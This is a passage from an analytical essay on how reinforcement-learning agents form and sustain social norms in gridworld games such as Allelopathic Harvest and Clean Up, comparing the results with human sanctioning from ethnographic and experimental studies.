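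The CNM groups also made more progress on the start-up problem. In Allelopathic Harvest, the dominant colour's average share of the field rose above 50 per cent, though some groups turned almost the whole field one colour while others stayed closer to an even mix. Most of the change happened in the first 100 million steps. After that the groups mostly kept their colour, although one fell back into free-riding. In Clean Up, the groups came to clean one type of pollution much more than the other.

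A uniform field could arise without a norm, for instance if the agents imitated one another. To test whether punishment maintained the pattern, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely an agent was to be hit while showing each colour. In Allelopathic Harvest, grey agents faced a clearly higher risk than agents in the dominant colour, especially early in training. In Clean Up, this difference was noisier and appeared later. Agents in the second most common colour faced an even higher risk, so an agent that tried to start a rival colour could expect to be hit more often. These figures compare risks between colours and do not measure the total amount of punishment.

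The classifiers quickly learned to tell punished scenes from unpunished ones. Their accuracy is partly self-fulfilling, because agents earn a bonus for doing what the classifiers predict. Classifiers that Vinitsky and colleagues trained without any influence on rewards took longer to settle. But a self-fulfilling prediction is close to what Hadfield and Weingast mean by a shared classification. People who expect their neighbours to punish something have a reason to treat it as punishable, which makes the expectation come true.

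Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue, though Vinitsky and colleagues do not say how many.

If the agents eat every berry that grows and each gets an equal share, the group earns a third less in an all-blue field than in an all-red one. In the red field, half the agents earn two points per berry and half earn one, an average of 1.5. In the blue field, everyone earns one. A complete switch from blue to red would therefore leave half the agents better off and none worse off. But the first agents to plant red in a blue field slow its growth a little and are likely to be punished.

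A blue norm is still much better than no norm. A field split equally between the colours grows a third as fast as an all-blue field. Even if every red and green berry in the split field went to an agent that preferred it, the group would earn only a little over half of what it earns from an all-blue field. The agents had managed to settle on one colour, but punishment then made it hard to switch to a better one.

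Evolutionary game theory may help explain why a group ends up with one norm and not another. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models norms as rules for responding to shared signals, such as traffic lights, and examines which norms spread when agents copy those with the highest payoffs. That analysis covers two-player games, though, and CNM agents never compare the payoffs of different norms.

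### Which parts of the design matter?

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time, a method called ablation. They ran these tests in Clean Up because it has fewer agents and runs faster, and they trained ten groups for each change.

The first change was to let the classifier keep learning. In the main experiments it stops partway through training, after 50 million steps in Clean Up and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest according to the paper's list of settings, and its classification of what the group punishes stays fixed from then on. With this change, the group's returns rose sharply at first and then fell.

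They offer two explanations. Agents stop free-riding early in training, while some are still firing at random. If random shots keep hitting agents that work, the classifier may learn that working is punishable. Alternatively, once hardly anyone free-rides, the record contains few examples of free-riders being hit, and later training may overwrite what the classifier had learned about them. Free-riding would then go unpunished and return.

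If forgetting is the cause, the norm fails because widespread compliance leaves agents with few examples of enforcement to learn from. Human groups face a version of this problem too, and the 2018 model of silly rules suggests one remedy, since rules that people often have occasion to enforce keep enforcement visible. CNM agents have no such remedy and depend on the researchers to freeze the classifier at a good moment. After the freeze, the agents can no longer learn that the group's norm has changed, which limits what the experiment can show about changing norms.

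In the second ablation, each agent learned only from the sanctions it had received itself. These groups earned more than groups without a classifier but less than groups with the full public record. Vinitsky and colleagues think they earned less than the latter because each agent had far fewer examples, which made its picture of the norm noisier. Even these agents had more help than a person would, because when an agent was punished, its classifier received the scene as the *punisher* had seen it. A person has to imagine that view, as a driver does when someone behind her honks.

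The third ablation set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9. An agent could now profit from firing at someone the group approved of, if doing so won it an extra apple. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of groups without a classifier. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact size of the pseudoreward or on the penalty being twice the bonus, though it may still require a pseudoreward of roughly this size.

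None of the three ablations shows how much of the benefit comes from *learning* the norm, because CNM agents also get a bonus for punishing that the comparison groups lack. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving agents the same bonus for punishing a colour chosen in advance. If those groups did just as well, learning what to punish would be unnecessary in these games, though it would still explain how a group can manage without anyone to pick the colour.

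### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier works from a single image, so it depends on violations leaving a visible trace. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to working out that a child took a cookie from the chocolate on his face. Many violations leave no such trace. For example, a driver who pushed into a queue a minute ago looks like any other driver. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier could learn from short video clips of what happened before each sanction, but they did not build one.

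In Allelopathic Harvest, the designers made colour show who had planted what and who had stopped working, which also narrowed the range of norms that could form. A group could settle on punishing grey agents or agents of a particular colour, but hardly on a norm about sharing berries with agents that had just been frozen, because no colour marked those that had refused to share. The agents selected a norm from the few that the game's design left open. They could also identify from the start which events counted as sanctions.

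Vinitsky and colleagues add that norms are not always worth having, since enforcement takes effort that a group could spend on something else. In an earlier version of the paper, they also warn that agents that learn norms from people could entrench existing human biases. Because of the bandwagon effect, if a human community punished one group slightly more often than others for the same conduct, a classifier of this kind could turn the difference into a rule, and the agents would earn a bonus for enforcing it. All the agents in these experiments had trained together, so the results do not yet show how they would do among strangers.

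### Agents that infer rules by reasoning

CNM agents need tens of millions of steps to form a norm. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that can learn one within a few hundred steps by treating norms as hypotheses about why others behave as they do. The agents use Bayesian rule induction, which means they start with a list of possible rules and adjust the probability of each as evidence comes in.

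The agents live in a world that combines several earlier games. They eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The list contains 68 possible rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. For example, one rule forbids taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. Each obligation has a time limit, and cleaners have 20 steps to do this.

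A learner assumes that the other agents want apples and plan sensibly to get them. It also assumes that they all know and follow the same rules, an assumption Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call shared normativity. This is often false, since the others may be learning too, but it makes the problem much easier because the learner can combine evidence from all the agents and doesn't have to work out what each one believes about the rules.

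Suppose an agent walks past an apple on a neighbour's land. This is odd behaviour for someone who wants apples, unless a rule forbids taking them. The learner compares how likely the behaviour is with and without the rule:

new odds of the rule = old odds × (probability of the behaviour with the rule ÷ probability without it)

The learner starts by giving each rule a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If walking past the apple is twice as likely when the rule exists as when it doesn't (an invented figure), each such observation doubles the odds. After nine observations the probability is above 95 per cent, the level at which the learner accepts the rule and starts to follow it.

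These experiments contain no sanctions. The agents comply because breaking a rule they believe in reduces their reward by one point, the amount they get for an apple. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a rule that nobody enforces is not yet a norm. Similarly, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) bases its account of norms on "sanction-sensitive actors", whose behaviour becomes more or less likely in response to sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it. Their experiments concern only how agents learn the rules. They consider the motive less pressing for machines, because designers can often build it in.

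### How newcomers learn the rules, and learn too many

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's first experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps among three experienced agents that followed five of the 68 rules. By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83 per cent of the rules the others followed, but it had also accepted many they didn't. It accepted roughly 13 rules in total, and the others followed only about four of those, or 32 per cent. Each condition was run 13 times.

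After 75 steps, the newcomer had accepted only 25 per cent of the real rules, but 47 per cent of the rules it had accepted were correct. With more observation, it accepted more of the real rules, but it accepted false ones even faster.

Some of the false rules were harmless near-copies of real ones. If cleaners must clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty, they will usually also obey a rule to clean it at 40 per cent. The learner considered each rule separately, so accepting the first did not count against the second. More strangely, the newcomer often concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The cleaners kept the river from ever getting that dirty, so nobody broke the supposed rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

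The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer still put the probability of this rule at only about 40 per cent, because it took the failures as evidence against the rule. A person would probably have noticed that the farmers were trying. Sanctions might have helped with both kinds of error, because a complaint from an unpaid cleaner would suggest that the obligation was real, and nobody would complain about a breach of an imaginary rule.

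The five rules benefited the group. The agents collected more apples when the experienced agents followed the rules than when they followed none, and fewer apple fields dried up. The cleaning rules contributed a lot to these gains, while the rules against picking apples in sparse patches had little effect because no agent ate the apples they saved.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that their agents need far less experience than agents that learn by trial and error, but the comparison is uneven. Their learner began with a list that contained the right answers, could see everything that happened, and had a reasonably accurate model of how the world works. A CNM agent starts with raw pixels and also has to learn to see, move, eat and fire. Language models also start with a great deal of knowledge about the world, but that has not made them good at learning by watching. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang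 and colleagues (2026) found that language-model newcomers to a gridworld with hidden rules learned something from sanctions against themselves but very little from how others behaved.

### Rules that survive and rules that appear

For a norm to last, new members have to learn it before the old ones leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with groups of six agents of different ages. At the start, three experienced agents knew the rules. When an agent died, a newcomer with the same role and almost no belief in any rule took its place. Each run lasted long enough to replace the whole group more than once.

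The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to obey it, so a newcomer could learn it from all five other agents. But the groups eventually forgot all the obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to just one role, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to watch.

How the agents handled uncertainty may have added to the problem. Every ten steps, each agent chose again which rules to follow, picking each rule with a probability equal to its belief that the rule existed. An agent might therefore give up on cleaning the river when it was halfway there and go back to eating apples. Anyone watching would then have less reason to believe that the obligation existed.

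In the last experiment, there were no rules to learn. Three agents, one in each role, began with a 5 per cent belief in each of the 68 possible rules. At that level, an agent follows three or four rules at a time, more or less at random. When the others see it acting as if a rule existed, they raise their belief in that rule and become more likely to follow it. Their behaviour can then convince the first agent that the rule is real.

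The groups did converge on shared rules in this way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan track the agents' belief in the five leading rules that ended above 95 per cent. They picked these rules for their high final belief, so the rise is expected. The finding is that all three agents came to believe in some of the same rules, when they could have kept disagreeing or given up on rules altogether.

Most of the rules that emerged were silly. The three most common each had a reported frequency of 0.61, which must mean eight of the 13 runs. One was useful and obliged egalitarians to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The other two forbade anyone to move when the river was more than 55 or 60 per cent dirty. In six runs the agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east.

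Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the fixed penalty for breaking a rule. An agent that believes in the rule about facing east loses a point whenever it breaks the rule, whether or not the rule helps the group, so it keeps obeying and the others keep seeing it obey. They expect agents to develop more useful rules if they are more strategic about which ones to follow. People can also ask what a rule is for, make exceptions to it and agree on a better one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave all of this to future work. CNM agents can't do it either, so a group that has settled on blue berries can't discuss whether red would be better.

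## Do the results hold with new partners and with people?

Vinitsky and colleagues tested CNM agents in the same groups and games where the agents had formed their norms during training. In the berry study, agents met only members of their own population, except in tests of single copies in a small room. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed a newcomer among agents it had never met, but the newcomer worked the same way as those agents and began with a list that included the agents' rules.

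Agents that learn together can adapt to one another's quirks and then do badly with new partners, much as a driver who had only shared the road with the same eleven people might do badly in the next town. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who don't test for it may mistake it for progress.

### Putting trained agents among strangers

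*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for overfitting that gives trained agents new partners. The test suite, Melting Pot, has 21 games, including Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up, and about 85 test situations. Researchers may train their agents in each game for as long as they like. In most of the tests, some of the other players are strangers. The agents' networks are fixed during testing, so the agents can adapt only by using what they remember from the current episode. Their score is the average number of points they earn, excluding the strangers' points.

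Melting Pot has "visitor" tests, in which strangers outnumber the trained agents, and "resident" tests, in which the trained agents are the majority. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both using the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it needs cars that do well either way. Other tests fill every place with copies of a single agent. A free-rider does badly in these because all the other agents are free-riding too.

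The strangers also learned by reinforcement learning. Leibo and colleagues rewarded them for particular acts, such as cleaning the river, and sometimes added a simple script that switched them from one behaviour to another. Several of the resulting situations resemble the problem of joining a community with its own customs:

| Game | Strangers | Best response for the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
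| Allelopathic Harvest | One visitor that keeps planting green in a group that prefers red | Fire at the visitor to limit its planting |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Twelve residents that plant green, joined by four trained agents that prefer red | Give up on red and plant green |
| Clean Up | Four agents that clean and rarely eat | Eat, and leave the cleaning to them |
| Clean Up | Four agents that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps | Clean while they eat, and eat while they clean |
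| Clean Up | One agent that cleans only if at least two others are cleaning | Keep two agents at the river at all times |

The test with twelve green planters comes close to testing whether visitors can read a local norm. Suppose the four visitors insisted on red and kept a fifth of the field that colour. Total growth would fall to 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 of that of an all-green field. If all 16 agents ate equal shares, each visitor would earn 2 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.72 of what it would earn by going along with green, even with double points for red berries.

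But Melting Pot's score does not distinguish an agent that follows a norm from one that exploits those who do. When a trained agent joins four others that clean the river and rarely eat, it scores highest by doing no work. In the terms of the 2026 essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, the score measures whether an agent is effective, not whether it is trustworthy. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the other agents' points, which would show whether trained agents harm the group they join.

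### Good results in training did not always carry over

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. They trained a selfish version of each, rewarded for its own points, and in most games also a "prosocial" version, rewarded for the group's average. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than an agent that picks its actions at random. Leibo and colleagues also trained some selfish agents directly in the test situations, so that their partners were familiar, and even these did poorly in Clean Up. Selfish agents therefore had trouble with the game's basic conflict between cleaning and eating, not only with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues do not single out Allelopathic Harvest when they discuss the results.

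In other games, the prosocial agents were the ones that overfitted. In one, a version of the stag hunt, two players earn four points each if both go for a stag. A player that goes for the stag alone earns nothing, while one that goes for a hare earns two points whatever the other does. Some prosocial agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but among strangers their scores fell closer to those of the random agent. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative ones could exploit them.

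The CNM agents' gain in food was also measured in training, and the prosocial agents show that a group can score well in training but lose much of its advantage among strangers. None of the algorithms in Leibo and colleagues' results was designed to learn norms from sanctions, and neither the CNM paper nor the berry study reports a test with strangers, so it is still unknown how well agents that learn from sanctions would do in one.

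CNM agents might struggle with new partners because their classifiers stop learning partway through training. Four agents from a group that punished green planters would still apply that classification in the field of twelve green planters, and they might start firing at the majority. To fit in, they would need a classifier that kept learning, but continued learning caused trouble in Vinitsky and colleagues' ablation tests. The berry agents would have a similar problem in a population with a different taboo.

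Melting Pot has since grown to more than 50 games and 250 test situations, and researchers have entered agents in a contest based on it. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses the entries and reports that the contest scored them relative to the baseline results in *Melting Pot 2.0*. An entry with a score above 1 did better than the best baseline, and one with a score below 0 did worse than the worst. This scale compares programs only with other programs, so an entry could score above 1 and still play badly by human standards. The analysis also relates each entry's scores to the demands of the situations to build a profile of its cooperative abilities. A profile is more useful than an average here, because an agent could earn a high average and still adapt poorly to local conventions.

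Melting Pot tests agents with new partners but not in new games. An agent trained in one game generally can't play another, because the games differ in what agents see and which actions they can take. So a good score in Allelopathic Harvest would not show that an agent could learn the norms of any other setting.

### People and agents in the same game

The new partners in Melting Pot are all software. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared learning agents with people in a five-player version of Clean Up with one type of pollution, where players have to leave the orchard to clean the river. When all five people in a group did a lot of cleaning, each ate about 372 apples per episode on average, compared with about 110 when nobody did. But someone who did little cleaning while the other four did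 a lot ate about 466.

In the experiment's identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each person saw only their own bar.

McKee and colleagues gave their agents a concern for reputation by adding a term to the reward for apples:

added reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

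The variable c is how much the agent has cleaned recently, and c̄ is the group's average. With α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, an agent loses 15 times as much for falling one unit below the average as for rising one unit above it. At each step, c shrinks by 3 per cent and then grows by one if the agent cleans. An act of cleaning therefore counts for half as much after about 23 steps and for less than 5 per cent of its original value after 100. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so this "reputation" is more like having recently been seen cleaning than like having a lasting good name.

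McKee and colleagues used these agents to predict that identifiable groups of people would clean more and score more points than anonymous ones, and that people would take turns at the river rather than divide it into territories. The 120 participants, whose average age was 21.5, played in 24 groups. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. Participants received a basic payment plus half a penny for each point they scored.

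The predictions held. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give these averages:

| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points per episode | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
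| Territoriality (0 = everyone shares the same area, 1 = no overlap) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Turn-taking also increased in both kinds of group, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Identifiability raised the agents' points by 78 per cent but people's by only 25 per cent. Some of this gap may be because McKee and colleagues gave people longer episodes and faster-growing apples. The experiment is better evidence that identifiability affects agents and people in the same direction than that it affects them equally strongly.

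The match on cleaning is also less impressive than it looks. The agents' added reward depends on information about how much the others have cleaned, and the anonymous condition degrades that information, so it would have been surprising to see no difference. The match on turn-taking is more informative because the reward formula has no term for turn-taking.

The 2025 paper by Hughes and colleagues reworks the 2021 study and uses the same 120 participants, so it is not a replication. It is also more cautious. The 2021 paper presents the model first and then checks its predictions against human data, whereas the 2025 paper starts with the findings that people cooperate when identifiable and fail to when anonymous, then offers a model that reproduces them. Hughes and colleagues say they don't claim reputation is necessarily what makes people cooperate in this game.

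The study provides even less evidence about learning norms from sanctions. Players could "ticket" one another, which reduced the target's score, but McKee and colleagues did not vary this tool and wanted to study a form of cooperation that would work without it. The agents also did not have to discover that cleaning was approved, because the reward formula measured reputation by cleaning. Hughes and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that Vinitsky and colleagues' bandwagon method might remove it if researchers combined the method with competition between groups to eliminate harmful norms.

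### Similar behaviour can have different causes

In this experiment, each agent started from random movements and trained for 100 million steps, while each person played 28,000 steps after a few tutorials. The human groups did not improve significantly between their first and last episodes in either condition, though with only 12 groups in each comparison, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the participants seem to have already had most of what they needed, including long experience of sharing chores with other people.

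On Hughes and colleagues' account, agents and people could end up taking turns for different reasons. An agent in the orchard can learn that apples become scarce soon after a cleaner leaves the river, which teaches it when to go and clean. It is unlikely to discover territories, because agents start by moving at random and so rarely stay in one small area. People don't start that way, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that those who have played video games are used to exploring the whole map. They may therefore miss the territorial solution too.

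Researchers can narrow down the causes by finding patterns that rival models don't predict. Other designs also get agents to cooperate in Clean Up, for instance by making them dislike earning more than others or by having them copy how helpful their partners are. Hughes and colleagues believe none of these designs would produce the difference between the anonymous and identifiable conditions, because none depends on knowing who did what. This supports the reputation model, but they argue it from how the designs work and did not run the rival agents in the same experiment.

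Participants' own reports also support the reputation model. On a seven-point scale of how much they cared what others thought of their cleaning, they averaged 4.0 for the identifiable condition and 1.8 for the anonymous one. This suggests that reputation mattered to them, but it doesn't show that they weighed it as the formula does. However, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in simulations of a different model, tracking reputations was not enough to make agents cooperate, but combining it with an added internal reward was.

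### The silly-rule effect in human groups

The evidence for the silly-rule effect lacks even this kind of comparison. Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Köster and colleagues tested the effect on groups of people, so it remains a hypothesis about human groups.

Researchers could test whether an extra, pointless taboo helps people by having some groups play the berry game with one taboo and others with the pointless one added. If the extra taboo helps by giving practice at punishing, as in the berry study, adults might gain little from it, because they could probably learn to use the beam in a short tutorial, as McKee and colleagues' participants learned to use their tools. If it helps by showing how many others will punish, as in the 2018 model, people in a group of strangers might still benefit. If the extra taboo improved players' estimates of who would punish but not their skill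 at punishing, that would favour the 2018 explanation.

### What a simulation can show without people

A simulation can be useful even if nobody has checked it against human behaviour. *Credible worlds* (Sugden, 2001) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of racial segregation, a simple gridworld. Counters of two colours sit on a board, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even if every counter would stay in a mixed neighbourhood, the board tends to separate into blocks of one colour. The model shows that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it. It doesn't show that a particular city became segregated this way, since discriminatory housing laws could produce the same map.

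Sugden argues that such models describe imaginary worlds, not simplified versions of the real one, and that we can draw conclusions about the real world from them only by inductive inference. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is a more credible account of what could have been true. In a passage that the teaching text *Introduction on Modeling* quotes, he adds that a model's assumptions have to fit both one another and what we know about real causes.

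By this standard, parts of the berry world are quite credible. People have trouble tracing an illness to something they ate long before, and they avoid things that get them punished. Other parts are less credible, such as the identical mark on every offender. Inferences from the game to human societies are weakest where they depend on that mark.

In a later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden considers two other views of what models do. Models might isolate what a single cause can do, or explore concepts that later contribute to a real explanation. The berry study has some value on either view, since it isolates the effect of an extra taboo and gives theorists a reason to consider the role of practice at punishing.

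A single simulation can also refute a claim that something is impossible. The CNM groups, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that a group can't settle on a shared norm unless somebody chooses it or the members can talk. Showing that human norms form this way would require evidence from human groups, ideally from experiments that change one part of the proposed mechanism and test whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. McKee and colleagues did this for identifiability, but their participants didn't have to work out a norm from sanctions.

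These gridworlds are not enough to show that AI could acquire human-compatible normative judgment, even though that is only a claim about what is possible. A simulation shows only that what happens in it is possible. Although a machine need not learn norms the way people do, none of the agents in these gridworlds learned a norm from people or had to follow one among people.

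## How much of the sanction did the designers supply?

An agent learning norms from people would first have to notice when somebody objected to something. A critic could argue that the designers of the gridworld experiments detected the sanctions for the agents and attributed them to specific behaviours. That would leave the agents only one of the three parts of normative competence, adjusting their conduct. The experiments would then show that the agents avoid what lowers their reward, which any reinforcement-learning agent should do.

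### Who supplied which part

The objection applies differently to the two main experiments, so it helps to take them apart.

| Part | Berry game | CNM games |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Designers, who chose the taboo berries | Agents, within the few options that the colours left open |
| How others see a violation | Designers, who made offenders change colour | Designers, who made colour show an agent's last work |
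| What counts as a sanction | Designers: the beam | Designers: every hit is disapproval and every unused chance to hit is approval |
| Motive to punish | Designers, who rewarded hits on marked agents | Designers, who rewarded hits that matched the classifier's prediction |
| Link from the sanction back to the act | Agents, who had to work out which berry had led to the hit | Agents, from a record that pairs each hit with the scene just before it |

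Köster and colleagues concede much of this in their 2021 manuscript, writing that they supplied the causal link between eating a particular berry and the trigger for punishment. But an agent still had to work out that pink berries led to punishment, when it couldn't see its own mark and the berries came in 24 colours. That is attribution, even if quick punishment made it fairly easy.

The objection is right about detection in both experiments, but only partly right about attribution. In the berry game, an agent that is hit loses points, and it doesn't need to recognize that another agent was responding to anything. It would have had the same thing to learn if a machine in the wall had fired at everyone who ate a pink berry. In the CNM games, Vinitsky and colleagues stipulate that certain events are sanctions and that all the agents know which ones they are.

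### A beam and a car horn

Vinitsky and colleagues discuss the difficulty themselves, using the example of a car horn, which can warn or admonish. Two people may disagree about which one a honk meant, though the context usually makes it obvious. A driver who worries that the context is unclear may add a rude gesture to show that the honk is a rebuke.

They also argue that the intention may not matter much. A driver who hears a warning honk may still feel punished by it, and the overall pattern of honking shapes traffic because people change how they drive. This explains why behaviour changes, but it explains less well how someone learns a norm. Suppose drivers often honk to warn cars waiting at a blind corner. A newcomer who treated every honk as disapproval would conclude that waiting there was unacceptable, and she might start honking at people who did it.

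The CNM games contain the same ambiguity, since agents also fire at rivals to get at their food. The record counts these hits as disapproval too. The first hit also leaves a mark meant to show that the target did something wrong, so an agent that a rival has just pushed away from an apple looks like an offender to other agents nearby.

Some evidence suggests that the beam became more like a sanction as training went on. In Allelopathic Harvest, CNM groups landed about as many hits in total as groups without a classifier, and in Clean Up they landed more. Because the CNM groups also earned more, Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have used the beam differently, not less. But the totals do not separate hits on free-riders from hits on rivals for food.

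Researchers could test detection directly by giving agents several beams that all hurt, only one of which followed the group's norm. The agents would then have to work out which beam was the sanction.

### What human sanctions look like

One of the few systematic records of everyday sanctions comes from the Ju/'hoansi, a Kalahari people who lived mainly by foraging until the late twentieth century. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) analyses notes on 308 conversations Wiessner heard in Botswana in 1974 and in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. Of these, 171 included criticism of someone's conduct and 22 included praise. This supports one simplification in the CNM games, which have negative sanctions but no rewards for good behaviour.

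| Form of criticism | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mockery, jokes or mime | 37 | 22% |
| Outright criticism or complaint | 71 | 41% |
| Harsh criticism | 59 | 35% |
| Criticism and violence | 4 | 2% |

Almost all of these sanctions were talk, and their force depended on what people expected to happen next. The Ju/'hoansi mostly used mockery to deflate someone who was showing off, and everyone knew harsher words would follow if he ignored it. After that, people were unlikely to share food with him until their anger had passed. A newcomer who didn't know this might have mistaken the mockery for entertainment.

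The target was within earshot in 69 per cent of cases, but it could still be hard to tell what he had done wrong. Complaints about relatives usually concerned general neglect, not a particular act. Old people who fell ill tended to blame their families for neglect, and the families knew this and carried on as before. In one village, people spent months trying to depose an ageing leader, and much of their criticism was about how much tea and sugar he consumed in secret. Wiessner describes the dispute as essentially a power struggle, but someone who took the complaints at face value would have learned a rule about consuming tea and sugar.

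Some of the criticism was also undeserved. According to the Ju/'hoansi, 6 per cent of it came from pure jealousy, and others eventually told the complainer to be quiet. To learn the norm from such a case, an observer has to notice the second rebuke and understand that it cancels the first.

#### Silence as approval

In the CNM games, every unused chance to punish counts as approval. Wiessner's counts show that this would often be wrong. Three or more people joined in the criticism in 128 cases, but everyone present took part in only 43. In the other 85, a total of at least 243 people held back, using the lowest number in each range Wiessner gives. Some disagreed with the criticism. Others wanted to protect a relationship, or stayed loyal to a relative even though they knew the criticism was fair. The most respected person in the camp held back in 28 of the 45 group cases where he or she was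 present.

People could even be penalised without being criticised. Every camp had capable adults who produced much less food than others. People rarely criticised them for it, but they had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Wiessner adds that her notes on conversations can't show when someone quietly withdrew help to signal discontent.

Her percentages are rough because she collected the notes for another purpose, did not sample villages or months at random, and a single offence could lead to several of the conversations. They also come from small communities where everyone knew everyone, so they may not apply to an office or a motorway.

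*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), a diary study in the Netherlands, found a similar reliance on indirect sanctions. Over two weeks, 257 adults reported violations that they experienced or saw. In the daily reports, participants had gossiped about the offender in 44 per cent of cases, confronted the offender in 35 per cent and avoided the offender in 35 per cent. They could report more than one response. Gossip, the most common sanction, happens in the offender's absence, so the offender could not observe it at the time.

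Participants also adjusted the sanction to the risk. They were less likely to confront an offender, and more likely to gossip about or avoid that person, when the offender had more power than they did or when they considered the violation more serious. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that confronting someone can also lead others to disapprove of, dislike or avoid the confronter.

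#### Why biased silence is worse than noise

A classifier like the one in the CNM games can learn a norm even when most violations go unpunished, because it gives equal weight to punished and unpunished cases.

The Dutch results point to a more serious problem. If people confront a junior colleague who arrives late but only gossip about a manager who bullies, a classifier that learns from open objections will treat lateness as a violation and bullying as acceptable. More data of the same kind would make it more confident in this mistake. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to recognise gossip and avoidance as sanctions, or know enough about power to understand why nobody confronted the manager.

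The sanctions an agent needs to recognise also depend on where it is used. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that people in countries with higher median incomes tend to find gossip a more appropriate response. Firms in those countries are likely to be among the early users of AI agents. If people there respond to an agent's violations by gossiping, the agent may hear few of their objections.

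### Who pays for punishment?

In the berry game, an agent earns a net reward whenever it hits an offender. This seems to be the opposite of human third-party punishment, which researchers often describe as a loss to the punisher. Wiessner's figures weaken the contrast. She looked for negative consequences for the punishers in 124 cases of group punishment and found them in only 11. These ranged from a tense atmosphere to the loss of a member of the camp.

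The Ju/'hoansi had ways of limiting the harm that punishing could bring on the punisher, and Wiessner doesn't conclude that this harm is naturally small. For example, men left it to women to complain about matters that might have led men to fight, and nobody had to take part. People who punished too often or too harshly got a bad reputation. Criticism also achieved less than the beam in a gridworld, which always takes points away when it hits. In 66 of the 171 cases the target showed no response, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of those complaints changed anyone's behaviour.

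The main difference from the berry game is that punishers received no direct reward. Most took a small risk and gained, at best, a more harmonious group to live in. Wiessner also found no case of people punishing someone for failing to punish, and writes that she has never seen one in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. She concludes that fear of being punished for staying out was not why people joined in.

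CNM agents have a motive closer to the human one, because their bonus represents an inner drive to punish what the group punishes. But every agent has this drive at full strength, whereas the Ju/'hoansi often held back from criticising someone even when they thought the group was right.

### Is this only ordinary simplification?

One could reply that every model leaves things out, and that a simple sanction lets researchers isolate the mechanism they care about. This is a good reply for the question Köster and colleagues asked about the effect of an extra taboo. The beam, the marks and the reward for punishing were the same with and without the silly rule, so none of these alone can explain the difference between the two conditions.

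The reply fails when someone uses the experiments to predict whether machines could learn norms from people, because an experiment cannot measure a skill that its design makes unnecessary. If an examiner taps a patient on the shoulder at every tone in a hearing test, the patient can press the button without hearing anything. Some CNM agents had classifiers that learned only from sanctions the agents had observed directly. These agents would be a partial answer if they had also had to find out what a hit meant, but their records still labelled each hit as disapproval.

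A better reply is that some societies do label offenders. Köster and colleagues compare their marks to outlawry in medieval Iceland, where others could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. Likewise, an agent in the berry game that hits a marked agent gains the points its target loses, in effect taking the offender's property. Letting punishers profit is therefore not an absurd assumption, though it holds only for a particular kind of legal order.

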